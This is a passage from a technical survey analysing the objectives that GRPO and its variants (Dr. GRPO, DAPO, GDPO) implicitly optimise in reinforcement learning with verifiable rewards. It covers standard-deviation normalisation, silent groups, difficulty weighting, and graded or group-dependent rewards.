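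The cap exists because a small group has too few answers to measure how hard a very hard question is. If p is well below 1/G, nearly every mixed group contains exactly one right answer. GRPO then divides by the same σ, √(G−1)/G, whether the model solves the question once in a hundred attempts or once in a thousand. On such questions it behaves like the mean-centred update with a larger learning rate.

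Scaling each objective to run from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1 makes them comparable. At p = 0.05, the success probability is 0.05 and the scaled arcsine is 0.144, while GRPO's exact objective is 0.061 for groups of eight and 0.074 for groups of sixteen. At p = 0.25, the arcsine is 0.333 and the exact values are 0.272 and 0.291, so GRPO's objective is about a quarter of the way from the success probability to the arcsine with eight answers and about halfway with sixteen.

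With the cap in place, the average of p now rises instead of falling in the earlier example, where question A (p = 1/2) improved at a rate of 1 and question B (p = 1/8) got worse at a rate of 0.7. With groups of eight, the weights are 1.86 and 2.26, so A contributes 1.86 and B about −1.58. The sum is positive, as it is with groups of sixteen. The average can still fall at these sizes, but only if the two rates are closer to equal. With groups of eight, B would have to get worse at a rate between about 0.82 and 1, compared with between 0.66 and 1 in the limit.

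### The stabilising constant

With the small constant ε that implementations add to σ, the weight becomes

E[σ²/(σ + ε)]/(p(1−p)).

If ε is much larger than σ, the denominator σ + ε is nearly the same for every group. The weight is then close to (G−1)/(Gε), which does not depend on p, so the objective is roughly proportional to the success probability. Davis and Recht plot the objective for several values of ε, and the curves approach a straight line as ε increases.

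A constant of 1 is large relative to σ, which never exceeds 1/2. At G = 8, it cuts the ratio of the weight at the extremes to the weight at p = 0.5 from 1.43 to 1.11. A constant of 0.0001 changes the divisor by at most 0.03% in any mixed group of eight, because σ is then at least 0.331. In the many-sample theory, even a tiny ε eventually matters as p approaches 0, but it does not matter at practical group sizes because the marks are discrete, which already caps the weight.

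### How large a group the arcsine needs

The ratio of w_G(p) to the arcsine weight is E[σ]/√(p(1−p)). Bay and Yearick approximate it for large groups by expanding the square root. The observed share of right answers has variance p(1−p)/G around p, and the function √(u(1−u)) curves downwards, so the average of σ falls a little below its value at u = p. Multiplying half the second derivative at p by the variance gives

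E[σ] ≈ √(p(1−p)) × (1 − 1/(8Gp(1−p))).

The correction is largest where p(1−p) is small. To keep the shortfall below a fraction δ, the group size must be about 1/(8δp(1−p)), which is proportional to the square of the arcsine weight. Bay and Yearick compare this approximation, shown in brackets, with exact requirements:

| p | G for 90% of the limit | G for 95% | G for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
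| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

A group of eight produces 93% of the limiting update at p = 0.5 but only 54% at p = 0.05. The approximation gives 67% at p = 0.05, which is too high because it does not account for the many groups with no right answer.

The shortfall changes the objective only because it varies across questions. Bay and Yearick infer that using the same group size for every question allocates too many samples to questions of middling difficulty and too few to very easy or very hard ones. That follows if the aim is to reproduce the arcsine gradient. Without an independent reason to prefer the arcsine to the success probability, the table is better read as a measure of how far ordinary training is from the limit than as a guide to allocating samples. Larger groups may still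 help because they make the gradient less noisy.

### Silent groups

All G answers are right with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1−p)^G, so a group is silent with probability

p^G + (1−p)^G.

For a question the model solves with probability p, the chance that all G answers get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. At G = 8 this is under 1% for p = 0.5, about 66% for p = 0.05 and 92% for p = 0.01. How often this happens in training depends on the mix of questions. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that lists how often the language model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They find that 59% of groups would have identical rewards at G = 4, 44% at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gives 43%, close to the formula's 44%.

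In the same data, 4.0% of the problems were never solved and 7.2% were always solved. Bay and Yearick treat this 11.2% as giving no learning signal at any group size, which overstates the share of problems that give none however large the group is. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, but a large enough group would sometimes include a right answer.

Training runs show similar rates. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of the logged groups were silent, meaning they gave no gradient, in a mean-centred run with G = 4. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), which trains models on reasoning and agent tasks with groups of eight, at least 37% of groups were silent. The share would have been below 6% if every question had the same success probability p, between 0.3 and 0.7. The silent share is a convex function of p, so questions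 of mixed difficulty always produce more silent groups than equally difficult questions with the same average p. A large part of a model's samples can therefore give no gradient even when its average accuracy is middling, because they come from questions it almost always or almost never solves.

The average update derived above already counts silent groups as zeros, so they do not add a bias against hard questions. Under the mean-centred rule, for example, about 92% of groups are silent at p = 0.01 and G = 8, yet the average update is still exactly 7/8 of ∇p, the same fraction as for any other question. The few mixed groups give updates large enough to make up for the rest. However, the updates for a hard question are noisy because the whole signal comes from these rare groups.

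*Self-Retrospection Distillation* proves that, whatever the group size G, getting one mixed group takes on average at least 1/p answers for a hard question, or 1/(1−p) for an easy one. For p = 0.01, the expected number is about 104 answers with groups of eight and 108 with groups of sixteen, because the larger groups are mixed nearly twice as often but each require twice as many answers.

Subtracting the group mean leaves no gradient when every answer in a group gets the same reward. A fixed baseline avoids this. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* gives right answers an advantage of +1 and wrong answers −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Since the score function ∇log π averages to zero, the expected update is 2∇p, so this rule still maximises the average success probability. An all-wrong group now lowers the probability of the answers it contains. At G = 4, this rule finished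 45.4 percentage points above the mean-centred one within a 200-step budget. At G = 8 the gap was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%, as expected if groups with no gradient were the main problem.

### Dynamic sampling

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the group mean and instead discard the silent groups, whose answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) is a variant of GRPO. The researchers noticed that the share of questions with all answers right kept rising during training, so fewer questions contributed to each step and the gradient became noisier. With dynamic sampling, the trainer keeps generating groups and discarding the silent ones until the batch is full of mixed groups.

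The effect on the objective depends on what replaces a silent group. Suppose the trainer draws another question at random. The discarded group would have contributed zero, so discarding it does not change the total contribution expected from each question drawn. What changes is the number of groups by which the trainer divides that total. If q_G(p) = 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G is the chance of a mixed group, the average update becomes

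(average of w_G(p) ∇p over questions) / (average of q_G(p) over questions).

The denominator is the same for every question, so it doesn't change their relative weights. On Big-Math with groups of eight, 56% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect answers, so dynamic sampling would multiply the average step by about 1.8. This factor grows if fewer questions produce mixed groups as training goes on.

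Alternatively, the trainer could keep sampling new groups for the same question until one is mixed. Every question would then contribute a mixed group, and its weight would be w_G(p)/q_G(p). For small p, the chance of a mixed group is about Gp, so the weight is approximately

√(G−1)/(Gp).

With resampling, the weight grows like 1/p near p = 0, as the slope of log p does, and like 1/(1−p) near p = 1. At G = 8, it is about 34 at p = 0.01 and 1.87 at p = 0.5, a ratio of 18, compared with 1.4 without resampling. The weight is no longer capped, and at the extremes it exceeds the weight the arcsine objective would give. The mean-centred rule would also have a weight proportional to 1/p near zero, so resampling would matter more at the extremes than the choice of divisor.

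When a group is silent, meaning that all its answers receive the same reward, DAPO replaces the question. Its published algorithm samples a batch of questions, generates a group of answers for each, and moves the mixed groups to a buffer. If the buffer is not full, the algorithm samples another batch from the dataset. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes an implementation that also accumulates groups with nonzero standard deviation across batches. Dynamic sampling as published therefore leaves the finite-group objective unchanged if the questions are drawn at random. The simulated DAPO run in Bay and Yearick's paper appears to redraw silent groups for the same question, in which case it follows the steeper objective.

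DAPO trains mostly on a narrow band of medium-difficulty questions, because it usually discards very hard and very easy ones. Xiong and colleagues criticise this as a bias, but ordinary GRPO's effective training data have the same composition, because GRPO gets no update from the groups that DAPO discards. The criticism is fair when DAPO is compared with methods that spend more samples on hard questions, including their own. One version of their method is designed to produce the 1/p weight. It samples further answers to the same question in rounds until it has enough right and wrong answers or reaches a maximum. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this version averaged 47.6% on mathematics benchmarks, against 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four, 45.9% for DAPO and 47.3% for GRPO with groups of sixteen. Each training step took 2.8 times as long as for GRPO with groups of four.

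Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling to an already modified GRPO, using groups of sixteen and a 32-billion-parameter model, and raised the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 42 to 50. They also report that training reached the same performance sooner because it needed fewer steps. If the relative weights stayed the same, the gain probably came from lower noise and larger average steps. However, *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on training a model for Chinese school mathematics, found that filling a batch with dynamic sampling took 3 to 9 times as many samples. Many of the discarded samples came from mixed groups that no longer fitted in the batch, so the model's developers tried saving those for the next step.

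Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, that dynamic sampling teaches the model to avoid its wrong answers to hard questions more than to repeat its right ones. They base this on the average advantage of an answer given that its group is mixed. This equals the average over all groups multiplied by 1/(1−p^(G−1)) for right answers and 1/(1−(1−p)^(G−1)) for wrong ones. At p = 0.1 and G = 8, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92.

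The calculation is correct for individual answers, but its conclusion does not hold for the update, because keeping only mixed groups also changes the proportions of right and wrong answers in the batch. At p = 0.1, right answers make up 10% of all answers but about 17.6% of those in mixed groups. Their share grows by a factor of 1.76, while their average advantage hardly changes. The share of wrong answers falls, but their average advantage grows in magnitude, and the product of the two also grows by a factor of 1.76. Both sides of the update must grow equally because the advantages in every group sum to zero.

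Gan and colleagues double the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half the answers are correct, and report average gains of about five percentage points over the best of GRPO, DAPO and another variant. Their change nearly doubles the weight of very hard questions, which may explain the gain even if dynamic sampling has no imbalance.

### Whether the group-relative advantage is biased

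Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, also study what happens once silent groups are set aside. They compare the mean-centred advantage R − k/G with the ideal value R − p, which uses the true success probability. Over all groups the two agree on average, because the average of k/G is p. In mixed groups they do not. The average share of right answers is then

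(p − p^G)/(1 − p^G − (1−p)^G),

which is above p for hard questions (p below 1/2) and below p for easy ones. At p = 0.05 and G = 8 it is 0.149, about three times the true value. Subtracting this inflated baseline makes advantages on hard questions too low on average, and the opposite happens on easy ones.

For very hard questions, where p is below 1/G, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, because a mixed group has at least one right answer and so k/G is at least 1/G. Yang and colleagues also show that when p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, the advantage is too low in more than 78% of cases for group sizes up to eight.

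They also argue that right answers to hard questions are underweighted, so that the model learns too little from them. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, a right answer in a mixed group gets an average advantage of 0.831, below the ideal 0.95. Nearly all of this gap comes from the factor of 7/8 that applies to every question. Wrong answers in mixed groups get −0.145 instead of −0.05, which pushes the model away from them harder than the ideal advantage would. The average mean-centred update from a mixed group at this p is therefore 2.6 times ∇p. Averaged over all groups, including those that give no update because their answers are all right or all wrong, it is 7/8 of ∇p. Individual advantages in mixed groups are biased, but this does not make the mean-centred update underweight hard questions.

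With the division by σ, the comparison does reveal a change in the objective. Yang and colleagues prove that for p below 1/G, a right answer's normalised advantage in a mixed group is lower on average than its ideal value, √((1−p)/p). At p = 0.05 and G = 8, the average is 2.35 and the ideal value is 4.36, a ratio of 54%. Bay and Yearick's calculation gives the same ratio because almost every right answer to a question this hard falls in a mixed group. Groups of eight therefore give such questions less weight than the arcsine objective does, but still more than they give questions of middling difficulty (2.47 to 1.86), whereas the average success probability would weight the two equally.

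To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues multiply each advantage by a factor based on how the question's share of right answers compares with the model's recent average accuracy. The factor gives more weight to right answers on harder-than-average questions and to wrong answers on easier-than-average ones. Adding it to GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. Right answers carry most of the weight on hard questions and wrong answers carry most of it on easy ones, so when the recent average is near 0.5, the factor raises the weight of very hard and very easy questions relative to those in between. It therefore changes the objective as well as the estimate of the advantage, so the higher scores alone do not show that the bias caused the lower ones.

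## Which questions get the training effort

Two papers describe a difficulty bias in GRPO but disagree about which questions it favours. Both calculations are right, but they measure different quantities. The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO argued that dividing by σ gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. That argument concerns the difficulty weight, which is how much a small gain in p counts. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, analysed the same advantage and concluded that GRPO neglects those questions in favour of ones of middling difficulty. They looked at the size of the update that a question contributes, which also depends on how easily p moves.

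### Weight and update size

In the one-parameter logistic model, the average update w(p) ∇p has size p(1−p) under the mean-centred rule (leaving out the constant (G−1)/G) and √(p(1−p)) under GRPO with many samples. Both are largest at p = 0.5. Compared with their values at p = 0.5, the arcsine weight at p = 0.05 is 2.3 times as large and the derivative of p is 0.19 times as large, so GRPO's update is 0.44 times as large. The table gives the size of the average update as a percentage of its size at p = 0.5.

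| p | Mean-centred | GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, unlimited G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 6% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 45% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The factor p(1−p) also appears in models with many parameters, where ∇p is p(1−p) times the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, call this difference the gradient gap. Its length varies between questions in a language model, so √(p(1−p)) alone does not determine the size of the update, as Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) warn in *Goldilocks RL*. They prove only an upper limit. If no token's score is longer than B and no answer has more than T tokens, the length of GRPO's average update is at most 2BT√(p(1−p)). This limit is highest at p = 0.5, but a hard question with a large gradient gap can still produce a larger update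 than a question of medium difficulty.

### Two meanings of difficulty bias

Li and colleagues rewrite GRPO's objective as a contrast between right and wrong answers, multiplied by √(p(1−p)), and treat the multiplier as the question's weight. They argue that training should not neglect a question the model solves once in ten attempts, because the model can learn from it, and that a question solved nine times in ten still needs work.

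For Dr. GRPO the multiplier is p(1−p), which they say reduces the imbalance without eliminating it. But removing the division by the standard deviation makes the imbalance worse, because very easy and very hard questions get even less weight relative to those of middling difficulty. At p = 0.05, the multiplier is 19% of its maximum, compared with 44% when the division is kept. The curve p(1−p) looks flatter on a graph only because it peaks at 0.25, whereas √(p(1−p)) peaks at 0.5. A larger learning rate would make up for the lower peak, but the relative imbalance would remain.

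Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, reach a similar conclusion by adding up the absolute advantages in a group. With k right answers out of G, the sum is

k√((G−k)/k) + (G−k)√(k/(G−k)) = 2√(k(G−k)) = 2Gσ.

With standard-deviation normalisation, the absolute values of the advantages in a group of eight answers add up to 5.3 when one answer is right and 8 when four are. One paper uses this sum to approximate the size of the update, and proposes a different divisor that makes the sum the same for every group containing both right and wrong answers.

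Standardising makes the root-mean-square advantage exactly 1 in every mixed group. In a group split seven to one, the odd answer out gets an advantage of 2.65 in size and the other seven get 0.38 each. The average size is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says GRPO gives its strongest signal on nearly decided questions, because a seven-to-one group has a small standard deviation and dividing by it inflates the advantages. That conclusion fits the odd answer's advantage, but not the group as a whole.

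No rule can both value a gain in p equally on all questions and give them all updates of equal size. In the logistic model, a constant weight gives updates of size p(1−p). Equal-sized updates need a weight proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), which is 5.3 times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5. GRPO's weight, 1/√(p(1−p)), is the geometric mean of the constant weight 1 and 1/(p(1−p)). Li et al. and Dai et al. both start by equalising update sizes, which strengthens the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions that Dr. GRPO was meant to remove.

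The mean-centred rule gives constant weight to changes in p, while equal update sizes correspond to constant weight on changes in the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). With large groups, GRPO gives constant weight to changes in the angle φ = arcsin(√p). For finite groups of G answers, Okonkwo and colleagues prove that GRPO's weight falls to zero at both ends of the angle scale, along ramps about 1/√G wide. With eight answers, the ramps cover roughly p < 0.12 and p > 0.88, so GRPO's weighting on the angle scale is uneven mainly for the very hard and very easy questions that the dispute is about.

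Yang and colleagues use "bias" in yet another sense, to mean the error in an answer's estimated advantage when silent groups are excluded. Even with division by σ, the estimate for right answers can still be too low on moderately easy questions, where p is somewhat above 0.5.

### Gradient shares on a real set of questions

How much the division changes training depends on how many questions have success rates near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick estimate the effect for the Big-Math problems, using each problem's recorded success rate as p. They assume each problem's gradient has size p(1−p) without the division and √(p(1−p)) with it, then compute each difficulty band's share of the total.

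| Questions | Mean-centred | GRPO, unlimited G |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme (p below 0.1 or above 0.9) | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Medium (p from 0.4 to 0.6) | 22.8% | 17.5% |

In the many-sample limit, dividing by the standard deviation increases extreme questions' share of the training effort by a factor of 1.78. In a simulation with 6,000 questions and groups of eight, Bay and Yearick measured a rise from 14.3% to 17.0%, a factor of 1.19. The increase is smaller because small groups limit the weight to √(G−1). Group size would not change the mean-centred share, since it shrinks every question's average update by the same factor, so the small difference between 13.9% and the simulated 14.3% probably comes from the sample of questions or the way the simulation measured them.

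The shares are based on the summed lengths of the questions' gradients and assume that all gradient gaps are equally long. In a language model, the gradients also point in different directions and can partly cancel, so a 17% share of the summed lengths may not correspond to 17% of the change in the parameters.

### The simulated training run

The simulation gives each of the 6,000 questions its own parameter, and the success probability p is a logistic function of that parameter. Bay and Yearick drew the starting difficulties from Big-Math and trained for 150 steps with groups of eight. The hardest quarter of the questions reached an average success probability of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under the mean-centred rule.

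Unlike in a language model, no two questions here share a parameter, so progress on one never helps or harms another, and both rules would eventually bring every question close to p = 1. The gap between 0.99 and 0.88 is therefore a difference in speed.

Some of that difference may have nothing to do with difficulty. On a mixed group, GRPO's step is σ and the mean-centred step is σ². Since σ never exceeds 0.5, GRPO's step is at least twice as large at the same learning rate. Bay and Yearick do not say whether they adjusted the learning rates to compensate. If they did not, GRPO's average update was 2.1 times as large as the mean-centred one at p = 0.5 and 3.0 times as large near the extremes. Only the ratio between those two numbers, 1.43, reflects a preference for extreme questions. A larger learning rate would give the mean-centred rule the rest of the increase.

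### Choosing the questions

A trainer can also redistribute effort by choosing some questions more often than others. Okonkwo and colleagues point out that every such choice changes the objective. If the trainer selects a question with probability v(p), its weight becomes v(p) w(p). Selecting in proportion to √(p(1−p)) would exactly cancel GRPO's many-sample weight, so training would again maximise the average of p.

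Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small second model to predict the standard deviation of a question's marks. In their standard set-up, they compare eight candidate questions and pick the one with the highest prediction 80% of the time, choosing at random otherwise. This concentrates training on middling questions more strongly than selection in proportion to √(p(1−p)). Across five language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, using the same number of processors.

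The gain suggests that moving effort towards questions with middling success rates can help, whereas dividing by σ moves effort away from them. It does not show that the arcsine weight is harmful, because the selected questions also produced far fewer silent groups and so wasted fewer samples.

### How long a hard question takes

The weight's effect on speed is easiest to calculate for a single question in the logistic model. If training follows the average update smoothly, the parameter moves at the rate h′(p) p(1−p). The success probability moves p(1−p) times as fast as the parameter, so

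dp/dt = (p(1−p))² h′(p).

The factor p(1−p) enters the rate of improvement twice, because it scales both the gradient and the response of p to the parameter. Its square is about 0.0001 at p = 0.01, compared with 0.0625 at p = 0.5. When training maximises the plain success probability, p therefore rises very slowly at first on a hard question, and a larger weight at low p partly offsets this.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advocates the average of log p, which has weight 1/p, and argues that this leads to very different optimisation dynamics from the average of p. To compare the objectives fairly, one can scale them so that all have weight 2 at p = 0.5. Integrating 1/(dp/dt) then gives the time to reach 0.5 from a starting value p:

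h = 2p: 1/(2p) − 1/(2(1−p)) + log((1−p)/p)
h = 2·arcsin(√p): 2(1−2p)/√(p(1−p))
h = log p: 2 − 1/(1−p) + log((1−p)/p).

For p = 0.01, these are about 54, 20 and 5.6 time units. The finite-group rows below use GRPO's exact weight, also scaled to equal 2 at p = 0.5.

| Objective | From 0.01 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 54 | 54 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 40 | 40 |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 32 | 32 |
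| Arcsine | 20 | 20 |
| Logarithm | 5.6 | 103 |

The logarithm is by far the fastest up to a success probability of 0.5 and by far the slowest afterwards. It takes about 108 units of time to go from 0.01 to 0.99, the same as the plain success probability, while the arcsine takes only 39. So although the arcsine's extra weight on nearly solved questions is hard to justify as a goal, it does shorten the last stretch of training.

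GRPO with groups of eight achieves less than half of the arcsine's time saving over the plain success probability, and an even smaller share on harder questions. For a small starting p, the training time grows like 1/(2p) under the success probability but like 2/√p under the arcsine. With a finite group size G, the weight stops rising once p is well below 1/G, and the time again grows in proportion to 1/p. Starting from p = 0.001, the success probability needs about 506 units of time to reach 0.5 and the arcsine 63, while GRPO with groups of eight needs about 359. Larger groups preserve the arcsine's advantage over a wider range of p but require more samples per step.

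These times leave out sampling noise. They also assume smooth motion, which hides a risk of taking larger steps. Suk and Duan derive a condition for stable progress that requires the step to shrink in proportion to 1−p as p approaches 1. GRPO's many-sample update shrinks only in proportion to √(1−p), so with a constant learning rate it eventually becomes too large. They suggest that this may explain why training sometimes stalls below perfect accuracy. In groups of eight, the cap on the weight makes the average update shrink in proportion to 1−p, but only because mixed groups become rarer. Each mixed group still produces a sizeable step.

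### When the choice of objective matters

With a single question, the choice of h changes only the speed of training. With many questions, the optimum Davis and Recht describe is still the same for every increasing h, provided the model can solve them all. If training stops before reaching that optimum, the model's strengths depend on the objective, because success rates on hard questions improve at different speeds under different objectives.

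A model that shares parameters between questions may come close to this simple case if training on one question rarely affects the others. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports that, early in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, gradients from different questions were close to perpendicular, so a small step for one question had little effect on another. The questions that produced a gradient at that stage also had similar success probabilities, so using a separate divisor for each question had almost the same effect as using one divisor for all of them.

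Suk and Duan found more interference in a simulated model that chooses among 100 answers using shared parameters. They trained it on situations with starting success probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and followed its progress on 500 randomly chosen ones. The model improved quickly on some and hardly at all on others, because the same updates did not suit every situation.

When questions compete for limited capacity, different objectives can have different optima even with unlimited training. In a made-up example, a model devotes a share x of its capacity to question A and the rest to question B, with p = 0.5x on A and p = 0.3(1−x) on B. The best division depends on h:

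| Objective | Best x | p on A | p on B | Average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Arcsine | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Logarithm | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Maximising the success probability puts all the capacity into A, where it yields more. Maximising the arcsine or the logarithm gives a lower average but some success on B. With groups of eight, GRPO also puts everything into A, because its weight on B can be at most 1.43 times its weight on A, which is not enough to offset A's higher yield (0.5 against 0.3). With groups of sixteen, the ratio can reach 2, which is enough to move the optimum.

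Davis and Recht's comparison with the logistic and hinge losses for classifiers has the same limits. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, such a boundary can make either loss as low as possible, just as a model that solves every problem maximises every h. If no such boundary exists, minimising the two losses may give different boundaries, just as maximising different objectives can give different models when the model's capacity is limited.

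However, the comparison understates the difference in speed. In the one-parameter model, −log p is the logistic loss. When the classifier gets an example badly wrong, at p = 0.01, the logistic loss has a slope of size 0.99 and the hinge loss a slope of size 1. At the same p, the arcsine has a slope of 0.0995 and the success probability a slope of 0.0099. Switching from REINFORCE to GRPO with large groups therefore makes the gradient on such a hard question about ten times larger, whereas switching between the logistic and hinge losses changes it by about 1%.

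Classifiers also need a substitute objective because the number of classification errors has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods cannot reduce it directly. That reason does not apply here, since the average success probability has a usable gradient, which REINFORCE estimates without bias. Replacing it with the arcsine therefore needs a separate justification, such as faster progress on hard questions or a preference for spreading success over more questions.

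## Where the arcsine result stops holding

The arcsine result assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that its reward does not depend on the other answers in the group, and that each question has its own divisor. It also assumes that the trainer uses every sample for a single update and applies no drift penalty. Many training runs break at least one of these assumptions. In some of these runs, the update is the gradient of a different objective, and in others it is not the gradient of any function.

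### Graded rewards

Some checkers give partial marks, for example the share of tests that a program passes. Let μ be the mean reward on a question and σ the standard deviation of the reward. With large groups, the same derivation as before gives an average update of ∇μ/σ. This is the gradient of some function only if σ depends on the parameters through μ alone. The mixed second derivatives of a function are the same in either order, so for any two parameters θ_i and θ_j we would need

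(∂σ/∂θ_i)(∂μ/∂θ_j) = (∂σ/∂θ_j)(∂μ/∂θ_i).

In other words, any small change in the parameters that leaves μ the same must also leave σ the same. This always holds for rewards of 0 and 1, because σ = √(μ(1−μ)).

A half mark is enough to break it. If q is the probability of a half mark, then σ² = μ(1−μ) − q/4, so two models with the same mean can have different spreads. Suppose the update were the gradient of a function h, and take the model round a loop:

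1. Hold q at 0.6 and raise μ from 0.4 to 0.6. Integrating 1/σ over μ shows that h rises by 0.64.
2. Hold μ at 0.6 and lower q to 0.2. This leaves h unchanged, because μ does not move.
3. Hold q at 0.2 and lower μ back to 0.4. The marks are now more spread out, so h falls by only 0.45.
4. Hold μ at 0.4 and raise q back to 0.6. Again h does not change.

The model is back where it started, but h would be 0.19 higher. No function can have two values at the same point, so h does not exist.

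The weight on a question also stops measuring difficulty. Suppose half the answers to one coding question pass 45% of the tests and the other half pass 55%, while half the answers to a second question pass every test and the other half pass none. Both questions have a mean reward of 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.5, so a small gain in the mean counts ten times as much on the first question as on the second.

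With large groups, the update for each question still points along ∇μ, so normalisation changes only the weighting between questions. In small groups, it can also change the direction for a single question. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three equally likely answers that earn 0, 1 and 3, sampled in groups of two. Dividing by σ in a group of two preserves only which answer scored higher, so a lead of three points counts the same as a lead of one. The middle answer earns less than the average of 4/3, so the gradient of the mean reward makes it less likely. Under GRPO, it beats the bottom answer as often as it loses to the top one, so the average update leaves its probability unchanged. The two updates point about 11 degrees apart. This cannot happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because the average update is always a multiple of ∇p.

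Yao and colleagues warn against subtracting a drift penalty from each answer's reward before standardising. The subtraction turns a right-or-wrong reward into a graded one and causes the same problem. A divisor that depends only on the mean would avoid it.

### Sums of several rewards

Trainers often add rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for following a format. The sum of two binary rewards can take three values, so dividing the policy gradient by the sum's standard deviation generally gives an update that is not the gradient of any objective.

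*CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that this divisor depends on how the rewards vary together. If two binary rewards each equal 1 with probability 1/2, the standard deviation of their sum is 1 when they always agree, 0.71 when they are independent and 0.22 when their correlation is −0.9. A question on which the rewards conflict can therefore get more than four times the weight of one on which they agree. The divisor also depends on each reward's scale. In one example from *CorrGRPO*, the variance of a single reward makes up 91% of the variance of the sum, so that reward largely sets the divisor for all of them.

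*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalises across the batch. If every reward is binary, the update again follows the gradient of an objective. Reward j contributes w_G(p_j) ∇p_j, where p_j is the probability of earning it, so with large groups the update follows the gradient of the sum of 2·arcsin(√p_j) over the rewards. The final normalisation only multiplies the batch by a common factor. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward this factor is √(B/M), where M of the B groups in the batch are mixed, and that the method otherwise matches GRPO.

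Liu, Dong and colleagues instead justify their method by showing that GRPO can give no more credit for earning two rewards than for earning one. In a group of two responses scored on two binary rewards, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Their method doubles the advantages in the second case. Removing the division by the standard deviation also doubles them, but they object that this produces fewer distinct advantage values than their method in larger groups.

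The number of distinct values is a weak reason to prefer a rule, because a designer who adds rewards has already decided that answers with equal totals are equally good. The same reply applies to *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, which objects that adding rewards first discards information about how each total came about.

A difference in scale between the rewards may explain the experiments better. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, GRPO without the division did as well as their method on correctness but failed to learn the format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so a plain sum gave format little weight. Standardising each reward separately puts them on a common scale, but it also cancels any difference in scale that the designer intended. The designer then has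 to set priorities by weighting the standardised advantages.

### Rewards that depend on the group

Some rewards depend on the whole group, such as a bonus for differing from the other answers, which is meant to keep a model's output varied. With these rewards, the baseline argument fails even without division by the standard deviation, because changing one answer changes the rewards of the others and hence the baseline.

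Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what mean-centred training does in this case. Let own(y) be the expected reward of answer y, and ext(y) the expected total reward of the other G−1 answers when y is in the group. The average update is proportional to

E[(own(y) − ext(y)/(G−1)) s(y)],

whereas the gradient of the group's average reward is E[(own(y) + ext(y)) s(y)]. The sign of the second term is reversed, so an answer gains from lowering the rewards of the others, as in a zero-sum tournament.

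In a group of two, either both answers get the bonus for being different or neither does, so subtracting the mean removes it. In a group of G answers, the update gives such a bonus (G−2)/(2(G−1)) of its proper weight, which is 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. Some methods multiply each answer's quality by its distance from the others, and their mean-centred update is not the gradient of any function.

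Dividing by σ shifts the outcome further, and no formula gives the size of the shift. Gao and colleagues calculated where training settles with four possible answers, of quality 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and a bonus for differing answers. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same task. The table gives the final probability of the best answer.

| Rule | G = 4 | G = 6 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
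| Mean-centred, calculated | 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.792 |
| Divided by σ, calculated | 0.686 | 0.814 | 0.713 |
| Divided by σ, trained model | 0.695 | not run | 0.717 |

Maximising the group's average reward would give the best answer a probability of 0.54. Dividing by the standard deviation moves the model towards that value at group sizes G = 4 and G = 8 but not at G = 6, so the improvement looks accidental. The division did not help on a second task, in which the model reproduced how people in a given country answered survey questions. With groups of four, the squared error was 0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it, compared with 0.197 before training. A rule that gives ext(y) the correct sign reduced the error to 0.074.

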